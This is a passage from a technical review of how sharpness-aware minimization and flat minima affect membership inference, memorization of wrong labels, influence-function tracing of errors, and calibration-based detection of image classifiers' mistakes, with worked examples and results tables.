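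The images near the top of the range matter most for the erasure argument, because a memorized wrong label has a score close to 1. Kim and colleagues report no drop in that part of the range under SAM. But CIFAR-100 has few wrong labels and they did not add any, so their experiment cannot measure how many wrong labels SAM keeps a model from memorizing.

### A narrower spread on unseen data

The second explanation is that SAM makes members easier to spot partly by making non-members look less like them. The confidence attack works best with a high threshold, around 0.92, so it mistakes unseen images for members when the network is extremely confident about them. SGD produced more such high-confidence unseen images than SAM did, both among those the network classified correctly and among those it got wrong. This difference is also relevant to calibration.

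Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model whose output for an input x is θᵀx, where θ is the vector of weights. The rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, and the vector y contains their labels. The model has more weights than training examples, so many choices of θ fit the data exactly. Inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, which is also the Hessian of the squared-error loss over the whole population.

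They represent ordinary training by the exact fit with the smallest θᵀθ, and SAM by the exact fit with the smallest θᵀ(I + ηΣ)θ, where η is a small positive number. The extra term penalizes weight in directions of high curvature. The proof has five steps:

1. Both solutions fit the training data exactly, so both give the same outputs for members.
2. For an unseen input, the output is normally distributed with mean zero and variance θᵀΣθ.
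3. As η rises from zero, the solution moves away from the ordinary one, θ₀, at the rate −(I − P)Σθ₀, where P projects onto the space spanned by the training inputs.
4. The variance therefore changes at the rate −2‖(I − P)Σθ₀‖², which is negative unless the vector inside is zero.
5. For small enough η, unseen outputs lie closer to zero. At every threshold, an attacker who treats large outputs as a sign of membership raises fewer false alarms and catches just as many members.

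The result extends to the likelihood-ratio attack, which in this model also reduces to a threshold on the size of the output.

A case with two weights and one training example shows the effect. The example is (1, 1) with label 1, and the inputs have variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The ordinary solution is θ = (0.5, 0.5), and its outputs on unseen inputs have variance 1.25. With η = 1, the solution is about (0.29, 0.71) and the variance falls to 0.84. Both solutions output 1 on the training example. If the attacker sets the threshold at 1, the attack wrongly flags 37% of non-members under the ordinary solution and 27% with η = 1.

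The theorem assumes that θ₀ stays bounded and that (I − P)Σθ₀ does not shrink to zero. The second assumption fails if inputs vary equally in all directions, because Σθ₀ then lies in the span of the training inputs. Kim and colleagues argue that this is unusual when there are many more weights than examples.

A more serious problem is how the model represents SAM. In a linear model, the Hessian of the training loss is XᵀX/n whatever the weights are, so every exact fit is equally flat. The proof therefore compares two preferences among solutions rather than a flat minimum with a sharp one. The penalty also uses Σ, the curvature over the whole population, whereas SAM can respond only to the training loss. If XᵀX/n replaces Σ in the penalty, the effect disappears, because the penalized solution stays within the span of the training inputs, where the only exact fit is the ordinary one. The theorem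 shows how a narrower spread of outputs would help an attacker, but the evidence that SAM narrows the spread comes from the experiments.

### Members are not errors

The higher attack accuracy under SAM doesn't mean that a monitor could pick out memorized errors more easily, because a membership attack detects training images whether or not their labels are correct. A perfect attack would flag a photograph of a cat labeled "cat" as well as one labeled "truck" if the network trained on both. Most training images in these experiments had correct labels.

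The attacks also used the networks' outputs, such as confidence and entropy, whereas *Curvature Clues* uses curvature. A network trained with SAM could leak more through its confidence while a curvature marker became useless.

The likelihood-ratio attack comes closest to a monitor of memorized errors. Networks that have memorized an image's wrong label give that label a far higher probability than networks that never saw the image, so such images should be some of the easiest training members to find. Since the attack worked at least as well on SAM networks, the output signal of strong memorization probably remains after flattening. But the attack takes a lot of compute because it requires many reference networks, and it would also flag rare images with correct labels.

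### Wrong labels under SAM

Experiments with deliberately added label noise test the fourth premise more directly. In their original work on SAM, Foret and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise in the training labels, and it still classified 77.9% of clean test images correctly. Later work examined which examples drive SAM's learning, when the network fits the wrong labels, and whether it eventually fits them.

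Correctly labeled images dominate early training because they are the majority and their gradients point in similar directions. As the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the mislabeled images begin to dominate. In linear models, SAM delays this shift when it takes a separate uphill step for each example. Suppose a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one come from the same class and share a feature, and the network gives each a probability of 0.12 for the wrong class. The correct label pulls the shared weight one way with a strength of 0.12, and the wrong label pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.88, so the net pull is 0.76 towards the wrong label. If SAM's uphill step moves each logit by 1, away from the example's own label, the two pulls grow to 0.27 and 0.95, and the net pull falls to 0.68.

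Baek and colleagues prove that in linear models this boost is greatest for the examples the model already fits best. Luong and colleagues use the same effect to explain why SAM shrinks the gradient entries that favor wrong labels.

In deep networks, though, this reweighting explains little. The gradient for an example is the product of two factors, the error in the predicted probabilities and the Jacobian, which measures how strongly each weight moves the outputs. Baek and colleagues applied SAM's uphill step to only one factor at a time. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and recorded the best test accuracy during training:

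| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM step in the probability error only | 54.1% |
| SAM step in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8% |

Nearly all of SAM's benefit came through the Jacobian. For a two-layer linear network, Baek and colleagues show that this part of SAM acts approximately like a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and the activations feeding into it. Adding such a penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage. Smaller weights and activations keep the outputs moderate, so correctly labeled images still have some loss after the network learns to classify them, and they keep contributing to the gradient.

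Moderate outputs also mean less saturation, so SAM's flatness in these networks is unlikely to come from more extreme predictions, unlike in the language models that Singh and colleagues studied.

Flatness did not reliably predict robustness in Baek and colleagues' linear experiments. A version of SAM with one uphill step for the whole dataset and a very large radius reached a flatter minimum, as measured by Hessian trace, but had lower test accuracy. Luong and colleagues improved on SAM without targeting flatness. Their method, SANER, halves the gradient entries that SAM already shrinks. On CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, it raised the best test accuracy from 61.2% to 66.3%.

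All these gains are in the best accuracy reached during training, but a developer may train past that point. In Luong and colleagues' experiments, networks began to fit the wrong labels after about epoch 100 of 200, once they had learned the correct ones. SAM slowed this but didn't prevent it. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, their SAM network had learned 30% of the wrong labels, which is around 7,500 memorized errors if half of the 50,000 labels were wrong. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) likewise finds that SAM starts to fit wrong labels later in training when 60% of the labels are random, and concludes that SAM needs early stopping on such data.

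The fourth premise is therefore only partly true for SAM, since a network trained with it can still contain thousands of memorized errors. None of these studies measured curvature around the remaining errors, so they don't show whether a curvature monitor would still find them.

### Fitting isolated points at a flat minimum

Theory gives reasons to doubt that the remaining errors exist only because SAM did not flatten the network enough. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) proves that, on a task where each input consists of d binary values, a two-layer network can memorize its training set and be as flat as any network that fits the data. Its error rate on all possible inputs is 1 − n/2ᵈ for n training examples, or 99.9% for d = 20 and n = 1,000. Another equally flat network makes no errors. SAM finds networks of the second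 kind in this setting, so something other than flatness must determine which kind it finds.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe how a flat network can fit isolated points. They study networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers, trained with squared-error loss. Neuron k has input weights wₖ and output weight vₖ, and is active only on inputs that exceed its threshold. If the top Hessian eigenvalue is λ, the training loss is L and no input is longer than R, then

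Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ λ/2 − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L).

A small λ therefore limits the size of a neuron's weights, but the limit is looser when gₖ is smaller. For a neuron that is active on a minority of the training examples, gₖ includes a factor equal to the square of the share on which it is active. With 1,000 examples, this factor is 0.25 for a neuron active on half of them and 0.000001 for a neuron active on one. Other things being equal, the second neuron's weights can be 250,000 times larger under the bound. A network can thus stay within a limit on curvature even with large weights, if its neurons rarely fire. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering", because the neurons' boundaries cut the dataset into small pieces.

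They also observed it when they trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, with noise of variance 1 added to the labels. A learning rate of 0.9 kept the top eigenvalue near the limit of 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples by the end, yet the weights remained large. The network's mean squared distance from the true function at the training inputs was 1.105, about equal to the noise variance, so it had largely fitted the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the distance was 0.055, and the neurons stayed active on many examples.

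Those two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of either. But Liang and colleagues varied the learning rate in a five-dimensional setting. Higher rates, which push training harder towards flat minima, left a larger share of neurons active on only a few examples.

In this theory, flat solutions generalize with enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, the dataset must grow about 45-fold to halve the lower bound on the worst-case gap between training and test error. The data requirement doesn't grow exponentially for networks with small weights, which is a reason not to treat weight decay and a large learning rate as interchangeable ways to reach flat minima.

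Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that a flat network can fit every label exactly, right or wrong, if all the inputs are distinct and lie on a sphere. A plane can separate any one point on a sphere from the rest, so the network can give each example its own neuron. If the labels are no larger than D and the network has no output bias, the top eigenvalue is at most (D² + 2)/n.

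Take an example on a sphere of radius 1 with label 1, and suppose a neuron must switch on only in the last tenth of the distance from the center to that example in order to exclude its neighbors. With an output weight of 1, the input weights need a length of 10 to produce the right output. The curvature of the loss on this example is then as follows:

| Quantity | Neuron active in the last tenth | Neuron active in the last hundredth |
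|---|---|---|
| Length of the input weights | 10 | 100 |
| Top eigenvalue in the weights, this example | 3 | 3 |
| Its share of the average over 1,000 examples | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Top eigenvalue in the input | 100 | 10,000 |

Isolating a point more tightly makes the loss much sharper in the input but leaves its curvature in the weights unchanged. The values would be the same if the label were −1, so a wrong label adds no curvature. A monitor of average curvature in the weights could easily miss an error stored this way. A monitor of curvature in the input, which Garg and colleagues measure, could find it if the network fitted ordinary examples with less steep neurons, although with cross-entropy loss, saturation could still flatten the loss around the error. Weight decay would discourage such errors because it penalizes large input weights.

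If every example has its own neuron, the Hessian trace of the average loss stays at about 3 regardless of the number of examples. SAM with a separate step for each example is thought to reduce this trace, so it might affect such neurons more than a large learning rate does. Neither of these 2025 papers trained networks with SAM.

Real images are harder to shatter than points on a sphere. In 50 dimensions, a network trained on noisy labels ended with a mean squared distance from the true function of 1.02 when the points lay on a sphere and 0.07 when they lay on 20 lines. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* also compares random inputs with 30,000 MNIST digits, using the same true function for both. The network quickly fitted the noise on the random inputs but resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps on the digits. Its errors on the digits were larger for images near the edge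 of the data, where a plane can separate an image from most of the others. If deeper networks behave similarly, a flat network can most easily store a wrong label for an unusual image.

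## Tracing errors to training data at flat minima

A developer who finds a wrong answer may want to know which training examples caused it. An influence function uses only the trained network to estimate how a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data. A memorization score measures this change by retraining networks. The influence estimate divides by the curvature of the training loss in the weights, so it can be inaccurate when that curvature is close to zero.

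### Dividing by the curvature

The influence of a training example z on a query q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. With n training examples, removing z raises the loss on q by about 1/n times this number.

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples cancel out. Removing an example z leaves a net push of ∇L(z)/n, and the weights move about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n before the curvature H of the remaining loss stops them. Multiplying this move by the slope of the query's loss gives the change in that loss. A mislabeled example should have a negative influence on correctly labeled queries, because removing it lowers their loss.

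Suppose a model has one weight w and an average training loss of ½hw² + ¼w⁴, with a minimum at w = 0, where the curvature is h. The loss on one of the 100 training examples and the loss on the query both have a slope of 1. Removing that example moves the minimum to the point where hw + w³ = 0.01. The influence formula leaves out the w³ term and gives a shift of 0.01/h.

| Curvature h | Estimated rise in the query's loss | True rise | Estimate with damping of 0.1 |
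|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.099 |

The formula assumes the flat bottom of the loss continues indefinitely, but the true loss steepens and stops the weight from moving further. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it. This keeps the estimate from exploding, but here it makes the estimate less than half the true value at low curvature. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the damped formula instead estimates the effect of retraining with a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

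With a single weight, low curvature multiplies the influence of every training example by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. With more weights, the ranking may change, because an example with a small gradient in a flat direction can outrank one with a large gradient in a sharp direction. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.1). A training example with gradient (1, 0) has an influence of 1, while one with gradient (0, 0.1) has an influence of 10.

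K-FAC can make this worse. In the earlier case of 100 memorized examples, it made private directions look 100 times too flat, which would make them 100 times too influential. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) compared curvature approximations on small networks trained on 8×8 images of digits. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues were the largest source of approximation error in most settings, and more accurate curvature better predicted the effects of retraining.

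*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead recommends leaving curvature out, partly because small eigenvalues are noisy. However, it judges methods by how coherent the top-ranked images look, not by whether they predict the results of retraining. It also criticizes influence functions for tending to pick out mislabeled and atypical images, but this tendency is useful for finding wrong labels.

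Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) also avoid inverting the Hessian in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They randomly vary the weights near their trained values and measure how the losses on two examples change together. On CIFAR-10, this predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues, but it did less well on a small language model.

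### Influence estimates in ordinary networks

Influence functions were unreliable in deep networks even without SAM. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported a rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results of 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay and 0.51 for one trained without it. Without decay, the Hessian was singular, meaning that at least one eigenvalue was zero. Decay probably helped because its penalty adds a constant to every eigenvalue, as damping does. Unlike damping, the penalty also applies during retraining, so the influence formula and the retraining use the same objective.

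The effect of weight decay varied across larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.69 for the relatively small LeNet but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 for ResNet18. These results do not isolate the effect of flatness, because weight decay can sharpen a minimum. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* reports cases where it does so without making the network more reliable. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the experiments. According to Hong and colleagues, it attributes part of the apparent fragility to how Basu and colleagues evaluated the estimates.

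Bae and colleagues found three main reasons why the estimates do not match the results of retraining from scratch. The formula describes a network that continues from its trained weights instead of starting afresh, damping holds it near those weights, and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. They argue that the estimates can still identify mislabeled examples.

Continuing from the trained weights matters a great deal for memorized errors. Suppose a network stores one wrong label in a private weight that equals the logit, and gives that label a probability of 0.999. The example's slope is −0.001 and its curvature is 0.000999, so the formula predicts that removing the example would raise its loss from 0.001 to 0.002. A network that had never seen the example might give the wrong label a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. The formula predicts almost no effect even though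 the memorization score would be close to 1. At a probability of 0.9, the predicted rise would be 0.11, about 110 times larger, so saturation makes the error hard to detect with the influence function too.

Tracing errors is also imprecise in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. A developer could use such a ranking to decide what to inspect, but not to prove what caused an error.

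### Flat minima of the validation loss

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, used influence functions to look for real labeling mistakes by human annotators. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the original CIFAR images with these noisier labels, and estimated each training image's influence on a clean validation set. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the standard formula's AUROC fell from 0.79 at epoch 60 to 0.66 at epoch 100, the end of training, which fits the idea that saturation gradually hides the errors.

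Ye and colleagues argue instead that even a perfect estimate of how the weights move would not be enough, because the formula assumes that the validation loss changes linearly with the weights. If the slope is 0.1 and the weights move by 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.01. The true rise is 0.015 if the validation loss has a curvature of 1, but 0.51 if the curvature is 100.

Their evidence is that AUROC closely followed validation accuracy during training, both for a method that uses the Hessian and for one that does not. This suggests that a poor Hessian estimate is not the only problem, but it does not show that sharpness is a cause. A network that has memorized more wrong labels would also have lower validation accuracy and smaller gradients on those labels.

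They also prove a bound on how often an influence estimate has the wrong sign. If the estimates have the right sign on average for both helpful and harmful examples, the error rate is at most

exp(−2μ²/R²),

where μ is a lower limit on the size of those averages and R is the highest validation loss within a small ball around the weights. With μ = 0.5, reducing R from 1 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.61 to 0.14. But R includes the validation loss itself, so a sharp network with a low loss can have a smaller R than a flat one with a high loss. Flattening can also shrink μ, and if μ and R both halve, the bound stays the same.

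Their method has three steps:

1. Tune a copy of the trained network on the clean validation set for 1,000 steps, using SAM.
2. Replace the training Hessian with the validation Hessian, H_val, because the copy is now near a minimum of the validation loss.
3. Replace the straight line with the quadratic term, because the slope of the validation loss is close to zero at its own minimum.

The score is ∇L(z)ᵀ H_val⁻¹ ∇L(z), and a high score suggests a wrong label. It mostly measures how strongly the tuned copy disagrees with the label. If the copy gives the true class a probability of 0.98 in a two-class problem, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit has size 0.02 for a correct label and 0.98 for a wrong one. The score squares this slope, so the wrong label scores 2,401 times as high. Tuning on clean data gives the monitor information about the right answer.

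The table shows the AUROC for finding wrong labels. GEX is an earlier method that averages over 32 tuned copies of the network.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, combined labels | CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, iterative solver | 0.597 | 0.658 | 0.575 |
| Standard formula, EK-FAC | 0.570 | 0.722 | 0.603 |
| GEX | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.902 |
| New score, tuned without SAM | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.898 |
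| New score, tuned with SAM | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.908 |

Flatness improves detection AUROC here by only about 0.01 or less. Most of the improvement comes from tuning on clean data and using a formula that suits the tuned network. When Ye and colleagues applied the standard formula to the SAM-tuned copy, its AUROC was 0.415, worse than guessing. Replacing only the linear term with the quadratic term raised it to 0.959. Flatness helped more when they used the scores to correct labels on CIFAR-100N, raising accuracy from 58.1% to 70.6%.

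The method's main drawback is that it needs trusted labels, although reducing the validation set from 10,000 images to 1,000 lowered the AUROC only from 0.965 to 0.937. The comparison also leaves out an obvious simpler score, the tuned copy's loss on each training label. The AUROC counts every wrong label in the dataset, including any the original network never learned.

### Influence functions for networks trained with SAM

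In Ye and colleagues' experiments, SAM is part of the monitor. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead studies networks trained with SAM from the start. The standard formula assumes that the trained weights minimize the average loss. SAM minimizes the loss at w + ε, where the uphill step ε also depends on the training data. Removing an example therefore changes both the loss and the point where SAM evaluates it.

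Ren and colleagues propose three estimators of how the weights would change:

- **SAM-HIF (fast)** uses the standard formula but computes the gradient and the Hessian at w + ε. It ignores changes in ε.
- **SAM-HIF** replaces H with H + H(dε/dw), which accounts for how the uphill step changes as the weights move.
- **SAM-GIF** adds up the example's gradients at w + ε over the training steps that used it, each multiplied by the learning rate. It needs saved checkpoints but no Hessian.

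The displacement can matter a lot. In the toy valley from the first section, the uphill gradient was about twice the ordinary one, so adding up ordinary gradients would miss about half the movement in that step.

The two Hessian-based estimators assume that the gradient at w + ε is zero after training, which is false even for the quadratic loss ½hw² with h > 0. The highest loss within a distance ρ of w is ½h(|w| + ρ)². This maximum is smallest at w = 0, where the gradient at the displaced weight is hρ or −hρ. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that SAM-HIF describes an idealized case. SAM-GIF follows the steps SAM takes in practice, but it ignores how removing an example would change the gradients at later steps.

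To test the estimators, they removed random training images, used each estimator to edit the weights, and compared the edited network's test accuracy with that of a retrained one:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 95.0% | 3,517 s | 78.9% | 3,244 s |
| SAM-HIF (fast) | 93.2% | 11 s | 72.1% | 13 s |
| SAM-HIF | 94.4% | 41 s | 72.1% | 42 s |
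| SAM-GIF | 95.0% | 5 s | 72.3% | 7 s |

With SAM-GIF, editing the network is hundreds of times faster than retraining it, but matching the retrained network's test accuracy is weak evidence that the influence estimates are right. Removing a few random images usually changes accuracy very little, so the unedited network might have matched it too. On CIFAR-100, the edited network was nearly seven percentage points less accurate than the retrained one.

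Finding wrong labels is a more relevant test. Ren and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained with SAM, and ranked the images with SAM-GIF. The most suspicious 40% of images contained over 90% of the wrong labels. A reviewer would have to check 20,000 images to find more than 4,500 of the 5,000 errors, which is much better than checking at random but still a lot of work.

They also compared SAM-GIF with the standard formula, using EK-FAC for the curvature. Removing the 10% of training images that the standard formula ranked lowest and retraining raised a network's test accuracy from 81.3% to 83.2%. Using SAM-GIF's ranking instead raised it to 84.2%. The reported uncertainties are around one percentage point, so this is only slight evidence that correcting for SAM improves the ranking.

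### Which failures come from flatness

Estimates explode in flat directions because the formula divides by curvature, but SAM is probably not the main cause of near-zero curvature. Large networks have many flat directions however people train them, and SAM also flattens the sharp ones. The sharpest direction in Foret and colleagues' SAM network still had a curvature of about 1, and the formula was accurate at that curvature in the one-weight example. A developer may still need to adjust the damping after flattening, because damping of 1 reduces the estimate by 4% in a direction with curvature 24 but by half in one with curvature 1.

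Saturation is a more serious problem because the gradient of a memorized error vanishes along with its curvature. If SAM saturates language models, as Singh and colleagues' results suggest, influence functions could miss memorized errors. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared influence estimates on a SAM-trained network with those on an ordinary one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

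The AUROC of 0.415 has a different cause. The average slope of the validation loss is zero at any of its minima, sharp or flat, so a formula that multiplies by this slope loses its signal. The training Hessian is also the wrong matrix for weights tuned on other data. A different formula recovered the information about wrong labels from the same weights, so that information was still in the network. A developer can avoid this failure by choosing a formula that matches how the network was trained.

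## Calibration and the detection of wrong answers

When a model answers new questions, a monitor has no correct labels to check the answers against. The simplest signal it can use is the model's confidence, the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Confidence can match how often the model is right, and it can be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A training method can improve one of these properties and damage the other.

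### Expected calibration error

If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an example with 20 predictions:

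| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.16. If every prediction in a bin has the same confidence, the AUROC for detecting the seven wrong answers by their low confidence is 0.66.

Now suppose the developer replaces the three confidences with the accuracies, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. The ECE falls to zero because the confidences now match the accuracies, but the AUROC is still 0.66, so the confidences are no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

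If a model is right 70% of the time and its confidence is always 70%, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score. If its confidence were instead 99% when right and 98% when wrong, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 29%. A developer could then catch all of its errors by setting a threshold between those two values.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* explains the difference by splitting a model's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss comes from confidence that does not match accuracy, grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right, and the rest is noise in the labels. For the model that always says 70%, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If every question has a definite answer, all of that error is grouping loss.

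### The entropy argument for SAM

Neural networks are often overconfident, and SAM tends to reduce this. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that SAM implicitly raises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Let p be the probability of the true label at the current weights, q its probability after SAM's uphill step of length ρ, and g the gradient. With one example per step, the argument runs as follows:

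1. If the loss does not curve downward too strongly along the uphill step, it rises by at least ½ρ‖g‖. Therefore q ≤ p e^(−ρ‖g‖/2).
2. Write H(p) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The losses before and after the step then satisfy

   loss after ≥ loss before − λH(p) + H(q), where λ = (1 − q)/(1 − p).

3. Because q is smaller than p, λ is greater than 1, so H(p) has more weight than H(q). Minimizing the loss after the step should therefore favor a high H(p), which means a less certain prediction at the current weights.

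The last step is weak because a quantity can fall without its lower bound falling. This bound is also very loose. With p = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and a gradient of length 2, the first step gives q ≤ 0.74. At q = 0.74, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.30, while the right-hand side of the inequality is −0.17. The right-hand side never exceeds the loss before SAM moves uphill, so the inequality is weaker than the fact that this move raises the loss.

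The experiments are better evidence for the effect. When Tan and colleagues increased ρ from 0.02 to 0.2, the entropy of the predictions kept rising. Baek and colleagues found that SAM acts partly like a penalty on last-layer weights and activations. This suggests a more direct cause, since smaller weights and activations give less extreme outputs. This explanation also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that SAM produces fewer highly confident predictions on unseen images.

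Raising entropy improves calibration only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, the ECE first fell and then rose as ρ increased, probably because the networks became underconfident.

### CSAM and the calibration results

Tan and colleagues also propose CSAM, a version of SAM that gives less weight to examples the network already fits confidently. When q is above 0.5, CSAM multiplies the loss after the uphill step by (1 + q)^(−γ), where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 1, the loss is multiplied by 0.53 for an example with q = 0.9 and is unchanged for one with q = 0.4.

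The table gives the ECE for several image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibration, divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. ViT-S/32 and ViT-S/16 are vision transformers.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Ordinary, then temperature scaling | SAM | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 2.36% | 1.06% | 0.86% | 0.50% |
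| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 3.95% | 3.38% | 2.11% | 1.93% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 3.39% | 1.80% | 1.52% | 1.18% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-S/32 | 9.11% | 2.63% | 3.04% | 2.88% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-S/16 | 9.72% | 3.66% | 1.76% | 1.58% |

SAM alone beat ordinary training followed by temperature scaling in four of the five rows. The advantage persisted on damaged images. On motion-blurred ImageNet photographs, the ECE of ViT-S/16 was 14.1% with ordinary training and 2.9% with SAM.

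Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since an overconfident network becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. SAM raised the accuracy of ViT-S/16 by 4.1 percentage points and cut its ECE by 8.0 points. If the ordinary network was overconfident in every bin, higher accuracy accounts for about half of the drop in ECE and lower confidence for the rest.

SAM's lead over other methods designed for calibration is less certain. On CIFAR-10, its ECE of 0.86% was practically the same as the 0.88% of MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, and the 0.91% of AdaFocal, which adjusts how much confident examples count. The paper also reports inconsistent ECEs for another method, dual focal loss, with 1.74% in one table and 4.74% in another for the same type of network with the same accuracy. The large gaps between SAM and ordinary training are more reliable than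 the ranking of the best few methods.

Tan and colleagues do not establish whether SAM's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. SAM improves the "AUROC" reported in several of their tables, but the paper never defines this measure for ordinary test images. The values look too high for error detection. For a wide residual network with ordinary training, they are 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.939 on CIFAR-100, while *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* found error-detection AUROCs of 0.931 and 0.885 for the same type of network. Tan and colleagues' AUROC may instead measure how well the probabilities separate the classes.

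### Does the confidence of a flat network reveal its errors?

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* measured both properties on the same networks. The results below are for a 110-layer residual network. The last row combines SAM with weight averaging.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.83% | 0.901 | 14.98% | 0.849 |
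| SAM | 2.55% | 0.942 | 10.24% | 0.861 |
| Weight averaging | 1.10% | 0.938 | 4.40% | 0.867 |
| Both | 0.45% | 0.941 | 2.30% | 0.874 |

Both flattening methods improved calibration and error detection. Plots of the predictions show that the combined method lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers and kept it high on right ones. The marker therefore grew stronger, which is direct evidence against erasure for monitors that use the confidence of image classifiers.

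The gains vary, however. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, SAM raised the AUROC only from 0.885 to 0.886, well within the variation between runs. Weight averaging raised it to 0.897 but left the ECE at 7.10%, so a method can improve detection without improving calibration.

Even the better monitors miss many errors. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the right answers from the 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10, 43% of the wrong answers also pass with ordinary training, and 33% pass with SAM. On CIFAR-100, about 66% pass with either method.

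How well confidence reveals errors also depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, the AUROC for detecting errors fell in the last phase while test accuracy was still rising. A developer who chooses the most accurate checkpoint may therefore get one whose confidence is a worse guide to its mistakes than an earlier checkpoint's. The paper proposes that flat minima reduce this kind of overfitting, as they do for a similar problem in networks trained to resist adversarial images.

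### Label smoothing improves calibration and can hide errors

Label smoothing has nearly the opposite effect to weight averaging in that wide network. It improves calibration by training the network towards less extreme probabilities, but makes errors harder to detect. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, it lowered the AUROC in all six combinations of network and dataset. For the 110-layer network, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.814 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.824 on CIFAR-100.

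Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the degradation to the gradients. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the labeled class and 0.01 for every other class, instead of 1 and 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so smoothing adds a downward push of 0.09 on the top logit when the top class matches the label, and an upward push of 0.01 when it doesn't. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the network is likely to be right, which narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

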